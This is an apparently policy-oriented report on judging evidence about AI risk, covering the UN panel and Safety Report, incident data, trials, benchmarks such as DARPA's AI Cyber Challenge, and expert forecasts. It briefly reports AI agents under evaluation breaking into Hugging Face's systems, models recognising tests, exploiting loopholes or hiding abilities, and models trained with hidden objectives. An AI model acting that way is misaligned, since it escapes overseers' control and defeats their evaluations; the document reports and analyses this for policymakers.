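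The UN panel's reference list has no such marks. In *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* (2026), the security specialist who blogs as flyingpenguin argues that the panel's account of Mythos repeats marketing. Mythos is an Anthropic model that found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The blogger's reason is that the account draws on two documents from Anthropic and one from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had used the model.

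The blogger gets a detail wrong, as the passage cites only one of the two Anthropic documents and its third reference concerns biological and other threats. The complaint is otherwise fair, because the sources for what Mythos found are the company that built it and an organisation that worked with it. Twenty pages earlier, the panel had warned that assurance about safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and it could have repeated that warning beside the figures.

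The blogger also faults the panel for leaving out a test by the security firm AISLE. AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's showcase findings with eight models that anyone can download, and one of the eight recovered the full attack on a 27-year-old flaw that the panel had used as an example. Recognising an already published flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so the blogger is wrong to think the test disproves the claim about Mythos. But the test does weaken the impression that only a restricted model could do such work, and a panel with a mandate to record disagreement should have mentioned it.

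In the panel's defence, few outsiders could have tested Mythos before the panel's deadline, because Anthropic had restricted access to it. Better evidence came later, when two AI models solved the hardest hacking test from Britain's AI Security Institute. That result supports the panel's general point about what leading models can do, but not every one of Anthropic's examples.

Although the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns at length about AI systems that work badly in most languages, its web page offers the full text of its *Preliminary Report* only in English and French. The summary is available in all six official UN languages, so a ministry that works in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish gets the main findings without the references, the disclaimer or the list of evidence gaps.

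### Missing subjects and old evidence

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their reasons are that scientific understanding is thinnest there, so a careful assessment is most useful, and that the UN panel would cover the broader concerns.

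The division of labour is sensible, but a reader of one report may not know about the other. Computer Weekly noticed that the 2026 edition touches only briefly on discrimination, which the 2025 edition treated in more detail. The coverage shrank even though nobody had found that the problem had gone away. A legislator who took the contents page for a list of the most important AI risks would mistake an editorial decision for a scientific finding. The report also contains little about older, single-purpose systems, such as software that scores benefit claims for fraud, because it covers only general-purpose AI.

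The age of the evidence is a harder problem. The Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, which was at least two months old when the report appeared and at least a year old by December 2026. One of the report's headline findings is that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. At the doubling rate the UN panel cites, agents would be able to complete tasks at least three times as long within a year.

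Some of the findings go out of date faster than others. A statement about what AI cannot do may be wrong within months, because a single new model can refute it. Findings that a capability exists usually stay true, though they may come to understate what AI can do. The descriptions of how researchers test models, or why companies keep data to themselves, have changed much less.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responds to this problem by publishing short thematic briefs between its annual reports. The first, released on 21 September 2026, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief as an "advance unedited version". A brief on a second subject, what countries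 need to benefit from AI, followed in November, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

A brief published within months of an event is far more useful to a government than a chapter published a year later, but the panel has less time to check it. The September press release, for example, repeats a sentence within one quotation. It also mixes careful statements with dramatic ones. The panel says that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, and does not treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The preceding paragraph ends with the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

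### A chair who campaigns

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, neither of which recommends policies. He recommended several in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, two days after the panel's brief. He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train or release it. He also said governments should license the most advanced AI, as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, and require liability insurance. He called for international agreements and described the dangers as "real and imminent".

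A person who holds these views may favour the evidence for them without meaning to. Bengio also has a stake in one kind of solution, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI. A chair also influences choices that are hard for readers to see, such as which subjects get a chapter. When the Safety Report narrowed its scope to emerging risks, it moved towards misuse and loss of control, which Bengio campaigns about, and away from copyright and bias. Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation, and the reasons given for it are good, but an outsider cannot tell how much his own priorities counted.

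There is evidence that the process restrains the chair. The Safety Report of February 2026 says flatly that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, which a campaigner would be unlikely to include. It also leaves open whether AI progress will stop or speed up. The UN panel, which he co-chairs, has 39 other members, who would have to go along with any exaggeration.

The interim version of the Safety Report, published in 2024, also drew a dissent from within its expert panel. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Irish member, Ciarán Seoighe, feared that the report's language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken its influence on policymakers. It is a good sign that his dissent is on record, although it also shows that concern about the tone predates Bengio's speech.

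It would be hard to find a chair who understands AI risk and has no opinions about it, and one who kept quiet about their opinions would not necessarily be less biased. Bengio's campaigning is at least public, so readers can allow for it. It would still be better if the two overviews had different chairs, because one person's judgement now affects both.

The greater danger is that people confuse the speaker with the panel. A newspaper could report that "the UN's top AI scientist" wants licences for AI, and a minister could then wrongly say that the UN panel had recommended them. The call for licences is one expert's opinion, which officials should weigh against those of other experts, whereas they can check the factual finding that AI agents broke out of a test.

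### Checking one overview against another

When the UN panel and the Safety Report reach the same conclusion, their agreement is often not independent confirmation, because some of the same people worked on both. Three members of the UN panel besides Bengio also contributed to the Safety Report: Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran. So did Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat.

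The UN panel also cites the Safety Report directly, and lists it twice in its references under different numbers. The panel cites it for the evidence dilemma, the statement about developers' goodwill, and the judgement that current ways of governing AI are insufficient. On these points the two overviews amount to one source. To find out whether a shared conclusion has independent support, an official has to follow the references in both overviews and check whether they lead to different studies.

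Other regular publications serve narrower purposes. Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly collection of statistics on AI research, investment, performance and policy, and is more useful for looking up figures than for judging how dangerous something is. The Singapore Consensus sets out the AI safety problems that researchers think most need work, which helps research funders more than regulators. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each maintain a database of AI incidents, where officials can look for cases too recent for the annual reports. The overviews are not wholly independent of these sources. The UN panel relies on the AI Index for its account of how far national rules on AI diverge, so a claim that appears in both may come from a single source.

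## What can each kind of evidence about AI risk show?

After tracing a claim to its source, officials still have to decide how much that kind of source can support. A minister can draw the wrong conclusion even when a count of news reports or a controlled experiment is accurate. The table lists the main kinds of evidence about AI risk, the usual mistake in reading each one, and a question for catching that mistake. It leaves out surveys and forecasts, which record what people expect.

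| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Usual failure | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | That a type of harm has happened | Readers take the number of reports for the number of harms | Out of how many uses, and who was looking? |
| Observational data | That two things changed together | Something other than AI caused the change | What else changed at the same time? |
| Randomised trials | That AI made a difference to these people on these tasks | The AI or the people have since changed | Which system, which people, and when? |
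| Benchmarks and capability evaluations | What a system did on a set of tasks | The claim is broader than the tasks | Does the claim match the test? |
| Laboratory demonstrations | That something is possible | Readers take possible for likely | How much did the researchers arrange? |
| Developers' own reports | Facts that only the developer can see | The developer chooses what to publish | What is missing, and who can check? |
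| Theoretical argument | What follows from certain assumptions | A doubtful assumption carries the conclusion | Which assumption matters most, and can anyone test it? |

### Incident records

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a type of harm can happen, as when a court finds that a fraudster used a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's account. But even thousands of incidents in a database do not show how common such fraud is, because the count also depends on how incidents get recorded.

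The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects its entries automatically from news articles. For the AI Incident Database, people submit reports, mostly from the press, and editors check and group them. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity of harm, so a trend that appears in both comes from the same data. All three count only harms that somebody noticed, connected with AI and wrote about. A faked video of a film star can produce a hundred articles, while a teenager whose classmates made a fake nude image of her may tell nobody. The victim of a well-written phishing email usually can't know that a chatbot wrote it.

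The databases also don't include the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred, so they can't be used alone to calculate how often it does. In an invented example, a database records 200 incidents in a year when 100 million people use AI, and 400 the next year, when 500 million do. A newspaper could truthfully report that incidents had doubled, even though the rate had fallen from 2 per million users to 0.8. Even that comparison assumes that journalists were equally interested in AI in both years, which is unlikely. Nobody has figures for AI like those that aviation regulators use to calculate accident rates, because regulators know how many flights took off and can oblige airlines to report accidents.

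### Observational data

Data on crime, jobs or health can show a trend but rarely its cause. Bengio and colleagues collected figures on cyberattacks from security companies and government agencies. Microsoft, for example, reported that attacks on people's accounts and passwords rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and wrote that this "may reflect adversaries' increasing use of AI". The rise may also reflect better detection or a larger supply of stolen passwords.

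Bengio and colleagues therefore looked for separate evidence that attackers were using AI for the task in question. They found plenty for phishing and deepfakes, and concluded that AI had very likely contributed to the rise. Another company had measured a 93% increase in the amount of data stolen by ten major ransomware groups' software, but Bengio and colleagues judged AI's contribution to that increase to be limited and probably secondary. Ranking AI's effects by the size of the increase would have put them in the wrong order, because the steeper trend had the weaker connection with AI.

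Researchers can better judge whether AI caused a change by comparing groups that AI affects to different degrees, such as workers in more and less exposed jobs. The comparison fails if the groups differ in some other way, for instance if rising interest rates hurt software firms more than hospitals.

### Randomised trials, and how they age

Random assignment deals with most of these other causes. If researchers choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks, other influences on the results should be about equal in the groups with and without AI.

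METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used this method in early 2025 to measure whether AI speeds up programmers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects (software whose code is public) that they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so a survey of them would have wrongly shown a speedup.

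METR claimed only that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed the developers it studied on projects they already knew well. Many people shared the result as proof of a broader claim, that AI slows programmers in general. But the tools might have helped a beginner, or an expert working in unfamiliar code, a good deal.

METR began a second trial later that year and published the results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. The trial had also become harder to run because many developers did not want to work without AI, even for pay, and some held back tasks that they would have hated to do without it. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the estimates may well understate the time saved. METR considered the new data weak evidence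 and began redesigning the experiment.

The first trial was sound, and its result still holds for the tools it tested, but anyone who quotes the 19% in December 2026 is describing tools that are nearly two years old. The second trial points to a problem that will get worse, because a trial needs a comparison group without AI, and people for that group are becoming hard to find. Trials that measure whether AI helps people do dangerous things will face the same problem.

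### Three questions for a test result

Most claims about what AI can do rest on benchmarks and other capability evaluations, which are quicker and cheaper than trials. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), suggests judging such claims by asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

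Some tests measure something directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic. Others are meant to measure something abstract, such as intelligence or reasoning, which researchers call a construct and have to infer from performance on tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A written test on road signs is a good measure of whether people know road signs, but it has low construct validity as a measure of whether they can drive.

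Salaudeen and colleagues apply the questions to GPQA, a respected science benchmark. It consists of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. Some developers have presented high scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues grade three possible claims:

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Their judgement | What a stronger case would need |
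|---|---|---|
| AI can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | Mostly supported | Guidance on how to interpret the scores |
| AI can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Needs more evidence | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
| AI has general reasoning ability | Largely unsupported | Other types of reasoning, and comparison with real graduate exams |

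They call these grades subjective, and another panel might draw the lines elsewhere. A claim that fails the third question may still be true, since other evidence could support it; failing only means that GPQA can't be cited as proof. This has legal consequences because, according to the brief, the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark results in classifying the risk of AI models.

The answer to the third question often depends on a single word. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, write that AI agents can "reliably" solve hacking challenges that take a typical human contestant up to an hour. But they measure the length of task at which agents succeed half the time, and few people would call that success rate reliable.

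### Where the 77% came from

The Safety Report's claim that an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in a competition shows how much readers can learn by asking the three questions. The report describes the result differently in its summary and in its chapter on cyberattacks. The list of key points at the start of that chapter gives a third version, in which the result placed the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams.

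The chapter's references lead to the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, concluded in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) use the organisers' records to describe the final. Seven teams each built an automated system combining language models with conventional security tools. The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours, searching real open-source programs for flaws and trying to repair them. Experts had created most of the flaws by hand.

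The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme's manager, Carney, put the total at 54 of 70, or 77%, on a slide headed "aggregate results". The winning system, Atlantis, found 43 by itself, according to its makers' paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). *PatchIsland* (2026), a later paper on Atlantis's repair software, gives 43 as the organisers' confirmed count. Those 43 flaws are 61% of the 70.

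The total of 70 was also wrong. DARPA has since corrected it to 63, which raises the joint result to 86% and the winner's to 68%. No single system reached 77% with either total.

No human teams competed in DARPA's final, so the comparison with 400 teams seems to come from a different contest, which Petrov and Volkov ran with the training company Hack The Box in March 2025. The best AI team came 20th out of 403 registered teams, which is in the top 5%. But 245 of those teams solved nothing, and some may never have tried. Among the 158 that solved at least one challenge, the AI team was in the top 13%. It solved 19 of the 20 challenges, or 95%, so the 77% cannot be its score.

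| Wording in the Safety Report | What the sources support |
|---|---|
| "an AI agent" | Seven teams' systems together; the best one found 43 flaws |
| "77%" | 54 of 70, later corrected to 54 of 63 (86%) |
| "present in real software" | Planted in real software by the organisers |
| "top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams" | Apparently the result of another contest |

An accurate but less striking sentence would say that seven AI-driven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, and that the best of them found 43. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 by the later count of Zhang and colleagues. A minister who quoted the incorrect 77% would still have been right that AI can find flaws in software. Not all the mistakes are exaggerations, since the corrected joint figure is higher than the one in the report. Somebody seems to have condensed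 several sources into one line, much as happened to Bengio's words in the title of a news page.

### Compared with what people could already do

Even the corrected figure doesn't show how many of the flaws people could have found without AI. Security engineers have long used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the same programs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws.

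The seven AI-driven systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. By this measure, AI's contribution was 22 out of 63, or 35%, well below 86%. For 15 of the 22, the organisers had also given the systems a hint by showing them the recent code change that contained the flaw.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. Zhang and colleagues ran the fuzzing in ideal conditions, and only on the parts of each program that they knew to contain flaws. The organisers had also deliberately made some flaws easy to find, to test whether the systems could repair them. Fuzzing's success also varied widely by programming language, which the average doesn't show. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs have to follow stricter rules. How much AI adds therefore depends on the software.

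In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this reasoning about marginal risk into a framework. They were writing during a dispute over whether developers should let anyone download their models. They asked researchers to identify the threat, describe the risk and the defences that existed without downloadable models, and show what risk those models added. Researchers should also consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available at the time mostly did not establish how much risk the models added.

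Researchers have since made more such comparisons, and in biology the newer results were more worrying than the older ones. The framework's requirement for a comparison was sound, but the reassuring conclusions people drew from it in 2024 are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

The framework also has a weakness that has become more important as models improve. If the baseline is whatever people can already use, it rises with every new model. If each release made attackers 10% more productive than the last, every developer could say its own release added little, but after ten releases attackers would be about 2.6 times as productive. Officials should therefore ask for the baseline's date, and compare a new model with the world before AI as well as with recent models.

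### Why the same system can score high or low

A benchmark score depends on more than the system's ability. The best-known problem is that a model's training data may include the test questions and their solutions, which would let the model repeat an answer it could not have worked out. DARPA's organisers wrote new flaws by hand partly to prevent this, but planted flaws may differ from those that programmers leave by accident.

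Another problem is saturation. Once most systems get nearly everything right, a test can no longer tell them apart or register further progress. For the Hack The Box contest, Petrov and Volkov chose 20 challenges, expecting AI to solve about half, but four of the seven agents solved 19. The makers of the best agent concluded in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that agents had reached a "performance ceiling" on such puzzles, but the contest set that ceiling by having no harder puzzles.

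Scores can also be much too low. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it better instructions and tools. Petrov and Volkov describe a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4o had scored 40%. After five weeks of elicitation, other researchers raised the same model's score to 92%.

In a second, larger contest, Petrov and Volkov's organisation entered three agents, which solved five, three and two of the 62 challenges. Another team's agent solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines, which the organisation's software was not designed to do. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, unless the testers tried hard to get a high one.

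In DARPA's final, some low scores had even less to do with ability. The systems that came second and third stopped making progress partway through, and Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause was one large program that needed about a terabyte of disk space. The scores reflected both how well the teams had prepared for such problems and how good their systems were at finding flaws. This is a failure of construct validity, and nobody could have detected it from the scores alone.

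Automatic marking can also overstate what AI can do. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write repairs for the planted flaws, then had experts read the repairs that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 38% of these repairs from one agent and 46% from the other. Some repairs stopped the crash without removing its cause, and a few introduced new bugs. If a company claims that its AI fixes most security flaws, policymakers can ask whether a person checked the fixes.

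### When the test is unlike the world

The aftermath of DARPA's final illustrates the evaluation gap between tests and real use. All seven teams published their systems for anyone to use, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were largely unusable outside the teams that had built them, because they depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure, which no longer existed. An official who read the results in August 2025 might have overestimated how soon the software could protect hospitals.

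But the gap was partly an engineering problem. Chin and colleagues adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, and it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects. A capability that is useless outside the test may become useful soon afterwards, once someone connects it to other software.

The gap is harder to measure when the model can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes while it lasted, so the cars polluted more on the road than regulators measured. An AI model may behave differently in a test without anyone having programmed it to, perhaps because test scenarios look artificial and resemble others in its training data. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 it became more common for models to tell tests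 from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

A model that recognises a test may act more cautiously, which would make it look safer than it is. It may also play along with an obviously fictional plot and do something alarming that it would not do for a real customer. So a good evaluation report explains how the testers checked whether the model had recognised the test, and whether its behaviour changed when they made the scenario more realistic. Without that information, good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of ability, because a model cannot easily fake a correct solution to a new problem. A low score is less conclusive, since a model can hide what it is able to do.

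### Laboratory demonstrations

A demonstration can show that something is possible. For example, researchers have trained AI models to pursue simple hidden objectives, and others have used an AI model to design a working virus, though one that infects only bacteria. Demonstrations do not show how often such things would happen if nobody were trying to cause them.

Bengio and colleagues observe this limit when they discuss tampering, in which someone interferes with an AI system's development to change how it behaves later. They accept the experiments on hidden objectives but write that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. Some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it, while others think that more capable models could hide such objectives better.

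The best way to judge the strength of a demonstration is by how much the researchers had to arrange. If they trained the model to misbehave, they have shown that training can produce the behaviour and that the behaviour may be hard to detect. If the model misbehaved during an ordinary task without encouragement, the result is better evidence of what might happen in normal use. Reports on both kinds of demonstration often have similar headlines.

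### Developers' own reports

Without developers' reports, policymakers would know very little about the newest models. But developers choose what to publish, so they can mislead readers without writing anything false.

The makers of the best agent in the Hack The Box contest reported that it ranked sixth overall "during the first 3 hours", before they paused it. In Petrov and Volkov's final table, the same agent is 20th. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the makers' account would have a much better impression of the agent. The contest also lacked companies that might have done badly. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that sell AI for hacking tests, and none accepted. They suspect that these firms had no need to prove themselves in public, which is plausible, but the contest provides no evidence of how good the firms' products were.

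A developer can also see misuse only on its own service. It can count the malicious accounts it has closed, but not the criminals who downloaded another company's model and ran it on their own computers. A fall in the number of closed accounts could mean that fewer criminals were using AI, or that they had gone elsewhere.

Developers' cautious statements also need careful reading. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with extra protection against misuse for weapons, it had not found definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to require this protection, but it could not rule that out. This statement mostly describes the limits of the tests, but a journalist could easily report it as a finding that the model was that dangerous, and a lobbyist could as easily claim that Anthropic had found no evidence of such danger.

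### Theoretical argument

Argument may be the only evidence about events that have never happened. A good argument shows what must be true for a harm to occur, so researchers can use it to decide what to measure. Readers can be misled, however, when the disputed point is hidden in an assumption they accept without noticing.

One argument is that AI will increase successful cyberattacks because it makes flaws easier to find. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders can use the same tools to find and repair the flaws first. Both arguments involve the same AI capability, but they differ over who will act faster. If hospitals take six months to install a repair, easier discovery favours attackers, who may need only days, but it may favour defenders if repairs are installed automatically overnight. Bengio and colleagues also note that defenders in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools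 because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, whereas attackers don't have to wait for one.

A government can find out how quickly its hospitals install repairs, so part of this dispute can be checked. Arguments about losing control of AI depend on assumptions that are much harder to check, such as what goals a future system would have. Such an argument can justify research or an inexpensive precaution before anyone has tested its assumptions, but it cannot show how likely loss of control is. An official who is offered a probability should ask where the number came from.

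## How much weight should expert surveys and forecasts carry?

There are no past cases of human extinction from AI to count, so an estimate such as "a 5% chance" summarises what some people believe. Such beliefs are worth collecting when there is no better evidence. AI researchers know things about the technology that outsiders don't, and ministers who ignore researchers' judgement will most likely have to rely on their own. But the figure depends on who answered, how the question was worded and how the answers were combined.

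### Where the 5% comes from

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and received 2,778 replies (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One of their questions was about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three versions, and nobody saw more than one.

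| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median is the middle answer, which is 5% in the first row. The mean is 16% because a minority gave very large figures. A campaigner could quote the mean and a sceptic the median, and both would be reporting the same answers correctly. Both figures cover extinction as well as a future in which people survive but permanently lose their power.

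The median in the last row is twice the median for AI causing such a disaster in any way. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way this could happen and so cannot be more likely than disaster from AI in general. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each group answered a different question. Perhaps people find a disaster more plausible when the question names a cause.

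Wording had an even larger effect on dates. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. The 2047 figure combines answers to two versions of the question. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

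Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw example odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, which may reduce the effect, but even a much smaller effect could still be large.

Grace and colleagues paid participants $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, but only 15% of those who received it took part. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had distorted the results much, though nobody can check the opinions of people who never answered. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median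 estimate of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. This may be because thinking about AI risk makes people worry, or because worried people think about it more.

The same group had run a similar survey in 2022. In the 14 months between the two, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the medians for disaster stayed at 5% and 10%. If respondents had calculated their risk figures from a view of how AI would develop, such a large shift would probably have changed those figures.

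The survey shows that concern about extreme outcomes extends beyond a fringe, since 58% of respondents gave them at least a 5% chance, and that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A minister can cite either finding as the opinion of the researchers who replied, but should not use the 5% in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measured probability.

### Specialists against trained forecasters

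People who know a subject well are not always good at predicting it. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 that brought together subject specialists and "superforecasters". The specialists studied AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers, while the superforecasters had a record of accurate short-term predictions, usually up to two years ahead.

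The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, across all causes, the median specialist put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the groups differed most over AI, which the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of causing extinction.

The participants then spent four months exchanging arguments and were offered money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. That may mean no decisive evidence existed, but some participants had more mundane explanations. They argued in written comments, and one participant, whose teammates mostly had anonymous usernames, recalled waiting more than a week for replies.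 About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The specialists were not a random sample of their professions either. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general, rather than what they know about AI.

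By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
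| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. That is a reason to give specialists some extra weight on the pace of AI progress, though it rests on only four results from one period of fast progress. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

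Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule. Before paying for a panel of experts, a ministry could extend the trend in the existing data, then ask the experts why they would expect a different result.

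### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but in some highly consequential areas they were systematically too high or too low.

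Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. Someone who knows that half of all bills pass can say "50%" about every bill and be perfectly calibrated without helping anybody. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible is 1. In this invented example, two advisers forecast the same four events.

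| Event | Outcome | Adviser A | Penalty | Adviser B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes an AI bill | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.01 |
| A regulator opens an inquiry | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.04 |
| A developer withdraws a model | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.09 |
| A court bans a chatbot | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.25** | | **0.04** |

Adviser A is perfectly calibrated, since half the events happened, but Adviser B is much more useful. Real scores usually fall between the two. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on the institute's forecasting benchmark in October 2025. Scores are comparable only when advisers answer the same questions, because an adviser who picks easy ones will look good.

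### Why a good record says little about extinction

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.5%. If no catastrophe happens, 75 years of waiting will have done little to settle this tenfold disagreement. Both forecasters will have excellent Brier scores, 0.0025 and 0.000025, because the first called the outcome 95% likely and the second called it 99.5% likely. An official who had trusted the two equally should then trust the more optimistic one only slightly more, at about 51 to 49.

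In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so it did not help settle their disagreement. The participants most and least worried about AI also largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-term indicators. When people expect the same events in the next few years, those events cannot show which of them is right about 2100.

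Short-term questions also tend to reward people who expect things to stay as they are. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that its no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Someone who always predicts no change may be right nearly every year but miss the rare change that matters most. But this is not evidence that people who always predict disaster are right.

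An official can still use both sets of figures by checking whether a precaution is worth taking under each. If it is worth taking even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, nobody needs to settle the argument first. If it is worth taking only at 5% or more, the decision depends on a disputed judgement, and the minister should say so.

### What the current panel expects

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, who answer new questions every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

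One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date of that agreement was 2050.

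These figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%), not 50%, because the 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. On the same figures, the chance reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies the medians of a group. The question is also about what panellists will agree on, which is slightly different from whether AGI will exist. The institute had to revise its first report on the panel in 2025 after a blogger found an error in how it had presented a question of this type.

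Conditional questions are still useful. A health ministry could ask biologists how likely a man-made epidemic is if AI can guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure, and how likely it is if AI cannot. The difference between the two estimates would show how much they think that capability matters, and testing the newest models would show which estimate applies.

The panel's short-term forecasts about AI have already needed correcting. When the round began, the best AI system on METR's measure could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the round began and before it had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, already close to the year-end forecast.

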